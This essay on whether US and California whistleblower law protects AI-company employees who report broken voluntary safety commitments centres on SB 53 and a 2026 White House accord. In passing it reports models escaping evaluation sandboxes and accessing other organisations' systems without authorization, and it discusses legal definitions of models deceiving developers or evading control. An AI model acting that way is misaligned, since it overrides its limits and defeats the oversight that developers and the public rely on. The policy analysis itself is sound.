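# Whether whistleblower law protects employees who report broken voluntary AI safety commitments

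## What whistleblower law protects, and what counts as an AI safety commitment

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Lawyers call a qualifying report a protected disclosure and the punishment retaliation, whether it is dismissal, demotion, threats or something less obvious. Legislators wrote most of these laws to address ordinary illegality, such as fraud, pollution or unsafe workplaces. But AI developers have made many safety promises that no law required, including promises to test their models, guard them against theft, and hold back a release if a model looks too dangerous. When a developer breaks such a promise, its employees are usually the first to know and sometimes the only ones. Whether the law protects an employee who reports the breach depends largely on how whistleblower statutes work and what legal form the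 promise took.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover reports of lawbreaking and the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

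### Five questions about any whistleblower statute

Whether a whistleblower statute covers a particular report depends on who made the report, what it was about, who received it, and what the person making it believed. The statute also determines what remedy that person has.

A statute's personal scope is the set of people it protects. Some statutes cover only employees, while others also cover contractors, job applicants or former staff. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only people who work for the government, so it does not protect an engineer at a private AI company.

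The usual obstacle to protecting a report of a broken commitment is the law's material scope, meaning the kinds of wrongdoing or danger that a worker may report. Many statutes protect only reports of legal violations, and often only violations of a short list of laws. A smaller number also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A company can break a voluntary commitment without violating a law or creating such a danger.

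Protection also depends on who receives the report. A statute normally lists the protected recipients, typically a supervisor, a regulator or a legislator. A worker who gives the same facts to a journalist, or to a friend at a rival company, may lose the protection she would have had with a regulator.

The usual standard is reasonable belief. The worker must actually have thought that she was reporting something the statute covers, and a person with her training and knowledge must have been able to think so too. She does not have to be right. But an engineer who correctly reports that an AI company promised a test and skipped it can still fall short of this standard if she had no reasonable ground to think the omission was unlawful or dangerous.

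Finally, whistleblower statutes differ in their remedies. A worker who wins may get her job back, lost wages, and money for other harm. Some statutes add a reward, usually a share of the penalty the government collects. Others offer so little, or take so long to deliver it, that they provide little protection in practice.

A worker needs a good answer to all five questions. For example, the federal Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of licensed nuclear plants and their contractors. If an engineer tells her supervisor that the plant skipped an inspection its license requires, she has reported a violation of nuclear safety law to someone the statute allows her to tell. If the plant fires her for it, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the plant to reinstate her with back pay. Her case would be much weaker if the plant had only told its neighbors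 that it would carry out the inspection, and no license or regulation required it.

### At-will employment and the missing general statute

These details matter so much in the United States because employment in every state except Montana is at will unless a contract provides otherwise. An employer may dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, so a dismissed employee has to find a specific law that forbids the reason for her dismissal. Courts in most states let a worker sue if the dismissal violates a clear public policy, but they generally look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, not in a company's own safety policy.

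There is no general federal whistleblower statute. Congress has legislated subject by subject, often after a scandal, and the Department of Labor now enforces more than twenty separate whistleblower laws covering areas such as trucking, aviation, nuclear power and corporate fraud. Sayidali and colleagues trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. When they wrote in August 2026, there was no whistleblower law specific to AI, though several proposals were before Congress. State laws are also patchy, and most protect only reports of legal violations.

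They illustrate this patchwork with a case in which an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body, they argue, it is unclear whether present law would have protected her. They are advocates who want Congress to act, but the uncertainty is real because she would have been warning of a danger, and most of the private-sector statutes require some specific kind of wrongdoing.

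### The legal forms of a safety commitment

A voluntary commitment here means a safety promise that no law required the developer to make. Breaking the promise may still have consequences under other laws, and which laws apply depends on the form of the promise and who received it.

The most familiar form of AI safety commitment is a published framework that explains how a developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example first published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of model capability. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily at first, but California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have them.

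Developers make other promises to a government. The main current example in the United States is the White House Accord of September 2026. Developers also make inter-company pledges, either to one another or jointly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded in 2023, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The Accord takes both forms, because its signatories made their promises to the President but signed together and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

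Statements to investors or customers need more care, because companies tell investors many things about safety that are not promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported two safety statements from the same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Altman's remark at least describes something OpenAI will do and could fail to do, whereas skipping a test would not break Anthropic's warning.

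A company can also make a safety commitment in its charter or by agreeing to a regulator's conditions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including one that let a safety committee keep its power to halt the release of a model. Contracts can contain commitments too, though the public seldom sees them. An agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced the same month requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). That clause served commercial ends more than safety, but it shows that two companies can write an outside check into a contract.

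### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a page of AI commitments at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and cites reports that Zuckerberg had drafted the text.

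The companies made four commitments. First, they will run internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems. Second, they will have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, they will have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Fourth, a committee of independent directors will receive reports from everyone doing this work and make sure the company deals with what they find.

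The Accord omits two things that matter to employees. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, but the Accord does not require an outsider to test each model before anyone uses it. None of the four commitments protects a worker who reports that her company has broken them. The control teams and auditors report to the board committee, but this gives them no assurance against dismissal.

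Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino noted, and it leaves legislation for later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An engineer will struggle to show that a company has broken its commitment if the company itself decides what counts as a sufficient control.

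The Accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3, 2026, and the White House then published a timetable, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The White House statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses weaker wording for the last item: each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants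 Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

The timetable makes some breaches easier to recognize. A company without an auditor could say in October that it was still looking for one, but in January an employee could report the failure to hire one with some confidence in her facts. She would still be reporting a breach of an accord that Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called "nonbinding".

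Governments had collected similar promises before the 2026 Accord. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Only four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) later signed the Accord. The 2023 pledge was more specific about testing than the Accord. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

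### An invented case: the skipped test

Applying the laws to the same hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. In this case, a large AI developer, big enough for SB 53 to apply in full, has promised that an outside evaluator will test every new model before staff across the company start using it in their daily work. Such a promise would make sense because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. Mascellino wrote that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got from evaluation environments onto the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

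The developer has made this promise in every one of the legal forms.

| Form | Where the developer made the promise |
|---|---|
| Published framework | The safety framework on its website |
| Pledge to a government | A document its chief executive signed at the White House |
| Inter-company pledge | A joint statement with rival developers |
| Statement to investors or customers | Its share offering documents and its sales material |
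| Charter or regulator's condition | Its corporate charter, and a condition that a state attorney general set when it restructured |
| Contract term | A contract to supply models to a federal agency |

Under a tight schedule, the developer skips the outside test of a new model and gives its whole staff access. No harm results. An engineer who worked on the launch learns that the evaluator never had access to the model, and she reports it. The developer fires her and does not deny that the report was the reason.

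The last detail helps her, since real employers nearly always give another reason. It separates problems of proof from the prior question of whether the law covers her report at all. That question is harder because no harm occurred, so her only evidence of danger is a missing precaution.

If no statute applies, the developer wins easily, because the engineer works at will and the company may dismiss her for her report even though it was true. To have a better case, she needs a law that makes skipping the test a violation, or one that protects warnings of danger and treats an untested model as dangerous enough to qualify.

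## Three views on whether broken promises are covered, and should be

Lawyers, campaigners and companies disagree about how often the law would protect the engineer, and about whether it should. Advocates for AI whistleblowers think existing law mostly fails to cover her. Some practicing lawyers think it covers more cases, because a company that breaks a public promise has often also made a false statement or breached a duty. Business groups want illegality to remain the test, so retaliation law would not cover reports that a company broke a purely voluntary promise. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

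### Risks that nobody has made illegal

The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) is still the best-known argument that the gap is large. It complained that many AI risks were not yet illegal. It also argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, so employees are some of the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements left employees free to complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Five of the thirteen signers still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and four of those five withheld their names.

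The signers asked companies, rather than legislators, to act. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban risk-related criticism, and not to take away anyone's vested equity over such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Companies would let staff raise concerns openly as long as trade secrets were protected, and would not punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed. These commitments would also be voluntary, so a company could adopt them and then break them, leaving the employee to rely on the same law that the signers had found inadequate.

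The letter is about unregulated dangers, which are not quite the same as broken promises, since a company can take a grave risk without having promised anything. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened to advise California on frontier AI gave an example of both, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. In a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the group wrote that doing so may clearly pose a risk and still "may not violate any existing laws".

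*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, discusses a harder example. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought a prosecutor might find a crime after a disaster, but they called the illegality "highly uncertain" and doubted that an employee could sue if the company fired her for taking the results to a government agency. They wrote before California passed SB 53, which forbids some misleading statements of this kind. But SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above a billion dollars, and the damage in their example runs to tens of millions.

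Most people who hold this view would protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who reasonably believes that a model poses a grave risk "should not have to identify a statutory violation" before she warns the government. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) go further in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. They would also protect a report that an employer has violated its public commitments, "whether stated on the company's website or at an AI forum". Their proposal fits the engineer's case best, and under it she would not have to show that the untested model was dangerous.

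Some advocates think the White House Accord has made the problem more urgent. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) wrote in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under self-policing, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Their evidence is mostly about OpenAI. The circle of advocates is also small. Karl Koch co-wrote that article and the pieces by Sayidali and Wilson, so the agreement among the three pieces is weaker evidence than it looks. But California's expert group read the law the same way.

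### When a broken promise is also unlawful

Whistleblower lawyers were making a more hopeful argument before the letter appeared, as in Ronickher and LaGarde's *Despite Regulation Lag, AI Whistleblowers Have Protections* (2023). On this view, nobody has to enforce the promise itself, because the conduct that breaks it may also break some other rule.

The broadest route to coverage is to report a broken promise as a false statement. If a developer tells investors that an outsider tests every model, and then skips a test, it has told them something untrue. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists a "discrepancy between public statements and internal reality" among the things an employee may report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. According to the firm's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, the SEC's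 program may cover even a privately held company if it has filed a notice of a private securities offering. An interviewee in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* expected consumers to use companies' safety disclosures as evidence of deceptive trade practices.

Lawyers who advise employers give similar warnings, though they too have a commercial interest in doing so. Debevoise warns in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that people who lose their jobs after raising concerns about weak AI safeguards may sue under California or New York law. The firm also suggests that companies check whether they can back up what they tell customers and investors about AI.

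A legislature can also make a voluntary promise legally binding. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it would make major AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. *Frontier AI regulations*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likewise calls the commitments in a developer's published framework legally binding. Anthropic wrote in support of the bill that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so it now protects one who reports that a large developer has departed from its framework.

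Contracts can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If the developer promised a federal agency an outside test, skipped it, and billed the agency as though the test had happened, the engineer may have a fraud to report.

The false-statement argument is harder to make if the company meant its promise and later changed its mind, because the law of fraud generally requires that the speaker never intended to perform. The engineer's report is therefore stronger if she can point to something the company said after it skipped the test, such as a sales brochure that still describes outside testing of every model.

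The argument has also had little testing on AI safety promises. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024, but their complaint concerned agreements that restricted workers from speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Wilson and colleagues say the complaint also argued that broken safety commitments defrauded investors, but the article they cite for this, by Ronickher and LaGarde, came out the year before the complaint.

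In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg wrote that state laws may protect employees who report fraud or deceptive practices, but they called existing law inadequate and urged Congress to act. Ronickher agrees with the signers of the open letter that workers need more protection, but disagrees with them about how much already exists.

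### Why business groups want a clear line

In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued against special protection for AI workers in a joint letter on SB 53. In the letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in part, they wrote that whistleblower laws "are intentionally tied to actions that are illegal so there are clear lines". They objected that "danger" is subjective, especially in research, where people try new things and disagree about what counts as a risk. If they are right, managers and employees can't know in advance which complaints the law protects.

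The groups also made a weaker claim, that existing law already covers AI safety. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of safety violations and dangers to public health, but Wilson and colleagues' summary of the act lists securities violations and several kinds of fraud, not safety. They also cited a section of California's Labor Code, but it deals with unsafe working conditions, a very different risk from a model that might help a stranger build a weapon. Their argument for a clear line, however, does not depend on either law.

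Confidentiality is a more practical worry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi took the concern seriously, saying in San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly. LawAI favors wider protection but accepts part of this concern. Its *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) by hiring one employee with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

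Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who hands over secret test records to prove a broken promise, without suspecting that anyone broke the law, does not get this immunity. Wilson and colleagues reply that employees can often report a safety finding without revealing the technical secrets behind it. That seems right for the skipped test, since a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that an evaluator never saw the model.

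Another argument is that legal consequences could lead companies to promise less. A company risks little by making a safety promise that nobody can hold it to. Once a breach can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a protected report to a regulator, its lawyers have a reason to make the next promise vaguer or advise against making one. The public could then end up with fewer precautions and less information.

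Something like this happened at Nike after the California Supreme Court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* in 2002. The court held that the company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, which left Nike open to a suit for false advertising. Nike then held back its corporate responsibility report, but it settled the case in 2003 and later resumed publishing such reports. Congress had acted on a related worry in 1995, when it shielded public companies from some investor suits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the companies label them as forecasts and warn of the risks.

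This argument is stronger against penalties than against whistleblower protection. Wilson and colleagues would forbid companies from punishing employees who report broken commitments, but they do not propose fining companies for breaking them. A protected report can still embarrass a company or lead to an investigation, so some deterrent to making promises would remain. Only companies that had made promises would face that risk. Wilson and colleagues see the same flaw in relying on securities law: if a company promised nothing and built a dangerous model, its staff would have no false statement to report. A law that protects warnings of danger avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the company made promises.

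Legislators can also stop developers from staying silent, as California did when it required large developers to publish a framework, although they cannot easily stop a developer from writing a vague one. Companies may also retreat from their promises for reasons other than fear of the law. Anthropic argued in its letter on SB 53 that without the bill, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete.

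### Where the views part, and what evidence would help

Much of the disagreement is about whether a promise has legal force. For published frameworks, cases will start to answer this. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A penalty or court ruling in such a case would show how closely a developer has to follow its framework. Comparing frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would help test whether enforceability makes promises vaguer. For a promise that no statute backs, like the Accord, the useful evidence is whether the company meant to keep it when it signed and whether investors or customers relied on it.

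The advocates disagree about whom an employee should be allowed to tell. The signers of the open letter wanted employees to be able to go public as a last resort. Wilson and colleagues would protect reports within the company and to the government but keep the ban on publishing trade secrets. Companies have their own reasons to enforce limits on disclosure. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that OpenAI said it had fired three employees in the fall of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, while the three said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. It would help to know how often whistleblowers have exposed real trade secrets and what agencies do with confidential reports. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of such exposure, but they were arguing for a bill and do not describe a systematic search. The case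 for going public is stronger if agencies do not act on confidential reports.

Some lawyers think existing law covers many breaches, but the claims an employee could bring may be worth little in practice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) gives several reasons. AI workers receive much of their pay in equity, which legislation does not explicitly protect. Many depend on their employer for a visa. When safety researchers report risks as part of their job, the employer may argue that this was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. The best evidence of what these claims are worth would be a record of how many AI workers bring retaliation claims, how long the claims take, and what the workers recover. Surveys of whether employees know about the law matter too, since a law they have never heard of will not encourage them to report. One AI employee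 quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

Other laws already offer evidence on whether the test should be danger or illegality. New York and Illinois protect private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and federal employees have had similar protection for decades. LawAI urged California's expert group to consider the federal model in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). The records under these laws should show many weak complaints and courts that disagree about what counts as dangerous if the business groups are right, or useful warnings that an illegality test would have excluded if the advocates are right.

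Some critics who wanted broader protection than SB 53 provides also worry about uncertainty in its danger test. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a worker would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to qualify. Even a lower threshold might not help the engineer who reports the skipped test, because a court could decide that a missing precaution is not a specific danger.

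## When a developer departs from its own published framework: California's SB 53

The engineer who reports the skipped test has a much stronger case if the developer made its promise in the safety framework that California requires. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires the largest developers to follow the safety procedures they publish. A developer that departs from those procedures violates a statute even if no one was in danger. California already protected employees who report violations of statutes. Most of the engineer's protection comes from that older law, and less from SB 53's own whistleblower provisions, which drew attention when the bill passed.

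### How a promise becomes a duty

The act applies in full to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in an online archive of AI laws). Because the section includes "comply with", a large frontier developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it violates the law.

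The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, the review of risk assessments before the developer decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and the risk from internal use. These three bear on the skipped test because the developer gave the model to its own staff and not to customers.

But the act does not specify what a developer must promise on any of the ten subjects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no specific standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer could probably satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it sometimes consults outside experts. If it writes that an outside evaluator will test every new model before staff across the company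 use it, it must have that testing done. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low minimum: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and don't violate it.

Section 22757.12(e) also bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. If the developer in the invented case later sells the untested model, it must, by the release date, publish a transparency report that summarizes, among other things, how far outside evaluators were involved. If the report describes an outside test that never happened, the developer has broken the law a second time. If the developer keeps the model in-house,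 it does not have to publish a transparency report, because under the act a company "deploys" a model only by making it available to someone else. It must still send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that breaks its framework or makes a forbidden statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but this doesn't affect the engineer's own suit, which would be about her dismissal. For the law to protect her report, the breach must be unlawful, but she doesn't need a right to enforce the framework herself.

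The Attorney General, however, needs people like her to report violations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the committee, but late amendments removed them. The state therefore has no routine way to find out that a developer did not run a test described in its framework.

### Two ways to report a violation

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who discloses information that she has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of law. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI relies on this section for its view that any employee may report a broken framework, and the text of SB 53 supports that view. The act added section 1107.1 to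 the Labor Code for certain AI employees, and subdivision (j) of that section expressly preserves everyone else's right to report SB 53 violations under section 1102.5.

Several features of the older law help the engineer. It applies even if reporting such problems is part of her job, a fact that employers sometimes use to argue against protecting safety researchers. It also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, so she might have had a claim if the developer had fired her for refusing to switch on access to the model. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* that a report counts even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation. This matters for the engineer because the manager she tells may well be the one who decided to skip the test.

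An employee may report breaches of the act's other duties in the same way. LawAI's examples include a misleading statement about a framework, a missing transparency report, and a failure to tell the state about a serious incident on time.

The newer section 1107.1 protects a covered employee, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of incident:

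- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

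It is unclear how many employees fit this definition. LawAI points out that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, since they help keep the weights safe, while a narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. LawAI expects the definition to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. An engineer who worked on a launch might or might not be covered. This matters less for the skipped test, because section 1102.5 protects her report of the violation either way.

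A covered employee gets some benefits that other employees may not. Her employer must notify her of her rights. A large developer must also give her an anonymous internal channel, update her every month on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. LawAI thinks that other employees would also be protected if they used this channel to report a violation, though the company doesn't have to open it to them. LawAI also notes that a covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. If she reports an honest but poorly grounded suspicion and the company works out who she is, section 1107.1 does not protect her.

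Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 also protect reports to slightly different recipients. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not among them, although developers must send their own incident reports there. An employee can report a violation to that office under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asked whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the nation's. The doubt about Congress is real, but the second question matters less because the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway and section 1107.1 separately lets covered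 employees use a hotline run by California's Attorney General.

That hotline also offers some confidentiality, although LawAI criticized the outside channels for not requiring any. According to the Assembly committee's summary of the hotline law, the state must keep the caller's identity and her employer's name confidential, but only during its initial review. Neither section expressly protects an employee who goes to the press or to another company.

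### Reporting a danger when nobody has broken the law

A covered employee may also report, without identifying a violation, that a catastrophic risk from her employer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. This protection was new for AI companies in California, since section 1102.5 protects only reports of unlawful conduct.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it,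 without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

LawAI points out that this provision doesn't protect an employee who foresees 49 deaths, hundreds of deaths in separate incidents over several months, or a huge cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out. The property threshold may also help employees less than it appears to. The report must still concern a danger to public health or safety, so a risk of purely financial loss, however large, might not qualify.

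The act also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Luskin objected that lawful government activity can be very dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. An employee who thinks a military agency is using her company's model recklessly may be unable to report that as a catastrophic risk if the use is legal.

The framework duty applies only to models above the computing threshold, but under the definition a covered employee may report a danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below it.

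This route would probably fail for the engineer. She knows that an outside evaluator never saw the model, which is a reason to worry but not evidence that the model could kill more than 50 people. Her case would be stronger if internal tests had already shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon and the outside test was supposed to check the safeguards. LawAI also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has violated a law, so the engineer could keep her job while the state did nothing about the model.

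### Are the protections an illusion?

In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press published an investigation that called the whistleblower protections an illusion. It misread the law when it reported that employees have protection only if a safety problem has already injured or killed someone, or if they predict a catastrophe. The requirement of death or injury is part of the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, and may report a violation that never harms anyone. When the newspaper asked Senator Scott Wiener whether his law protects people who speak up before harm occurs, he answered correctly, though tentatively, that he thought it would be "before or after".

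The newspaper's other main complaint is much better founded. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them and limited the new section to employees in risk-related jobs. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors and allow reports of a much wider range of hazards than the amended bill does. Wiener's office did not say who had asked for the changes.

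Luskin went further and called the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". She argued that its thresholds would make litigation long and expensive, and that courts would dismiss many valid cases. She was also unsure how to read the act's provision preserving other whistleblower law for employees outside the new section. But subdivision (j) is fairly clear, since it expressly mentions the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53. Luskin also noted that California employees can sue under the common law without meeting the act's thresholds if their dismissal offends public policy.

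LawAI's view is closer to the text. LawAI found that SB 53 greatly improved the law but only partly succeeded in protecting whistleblowers, and it counted the larger number of reportable violations as the main success. The critics are right that an employee who warns of a danger must meet a very high standard, but an employee who reports a broken framework, the case at issue here, does not have to meet it.

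### Vague frameworks and amended ones

How much the framework duty requires depends on the framework's wording. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was about that wording. OpenAI's safety report for the release, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treated the model as the company's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

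OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It told Nolan that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

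An OpenAI employee who had reported the same thing would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company had departed from its framework, but she would not have had to win this argument. The fact that a lawyer outside the company read the requirement the same way would have helped her. Her position would have been much weaker if the framework had promised safeguards "where appropriate", because almost anything the company did would be consistent with that.

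Frameworks may stay vague for some time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the required level of detail as something California has yet to decide. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urged Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to replace qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones. An employee can more easily show that a company crossed a numerical threshold than a qualitative one.

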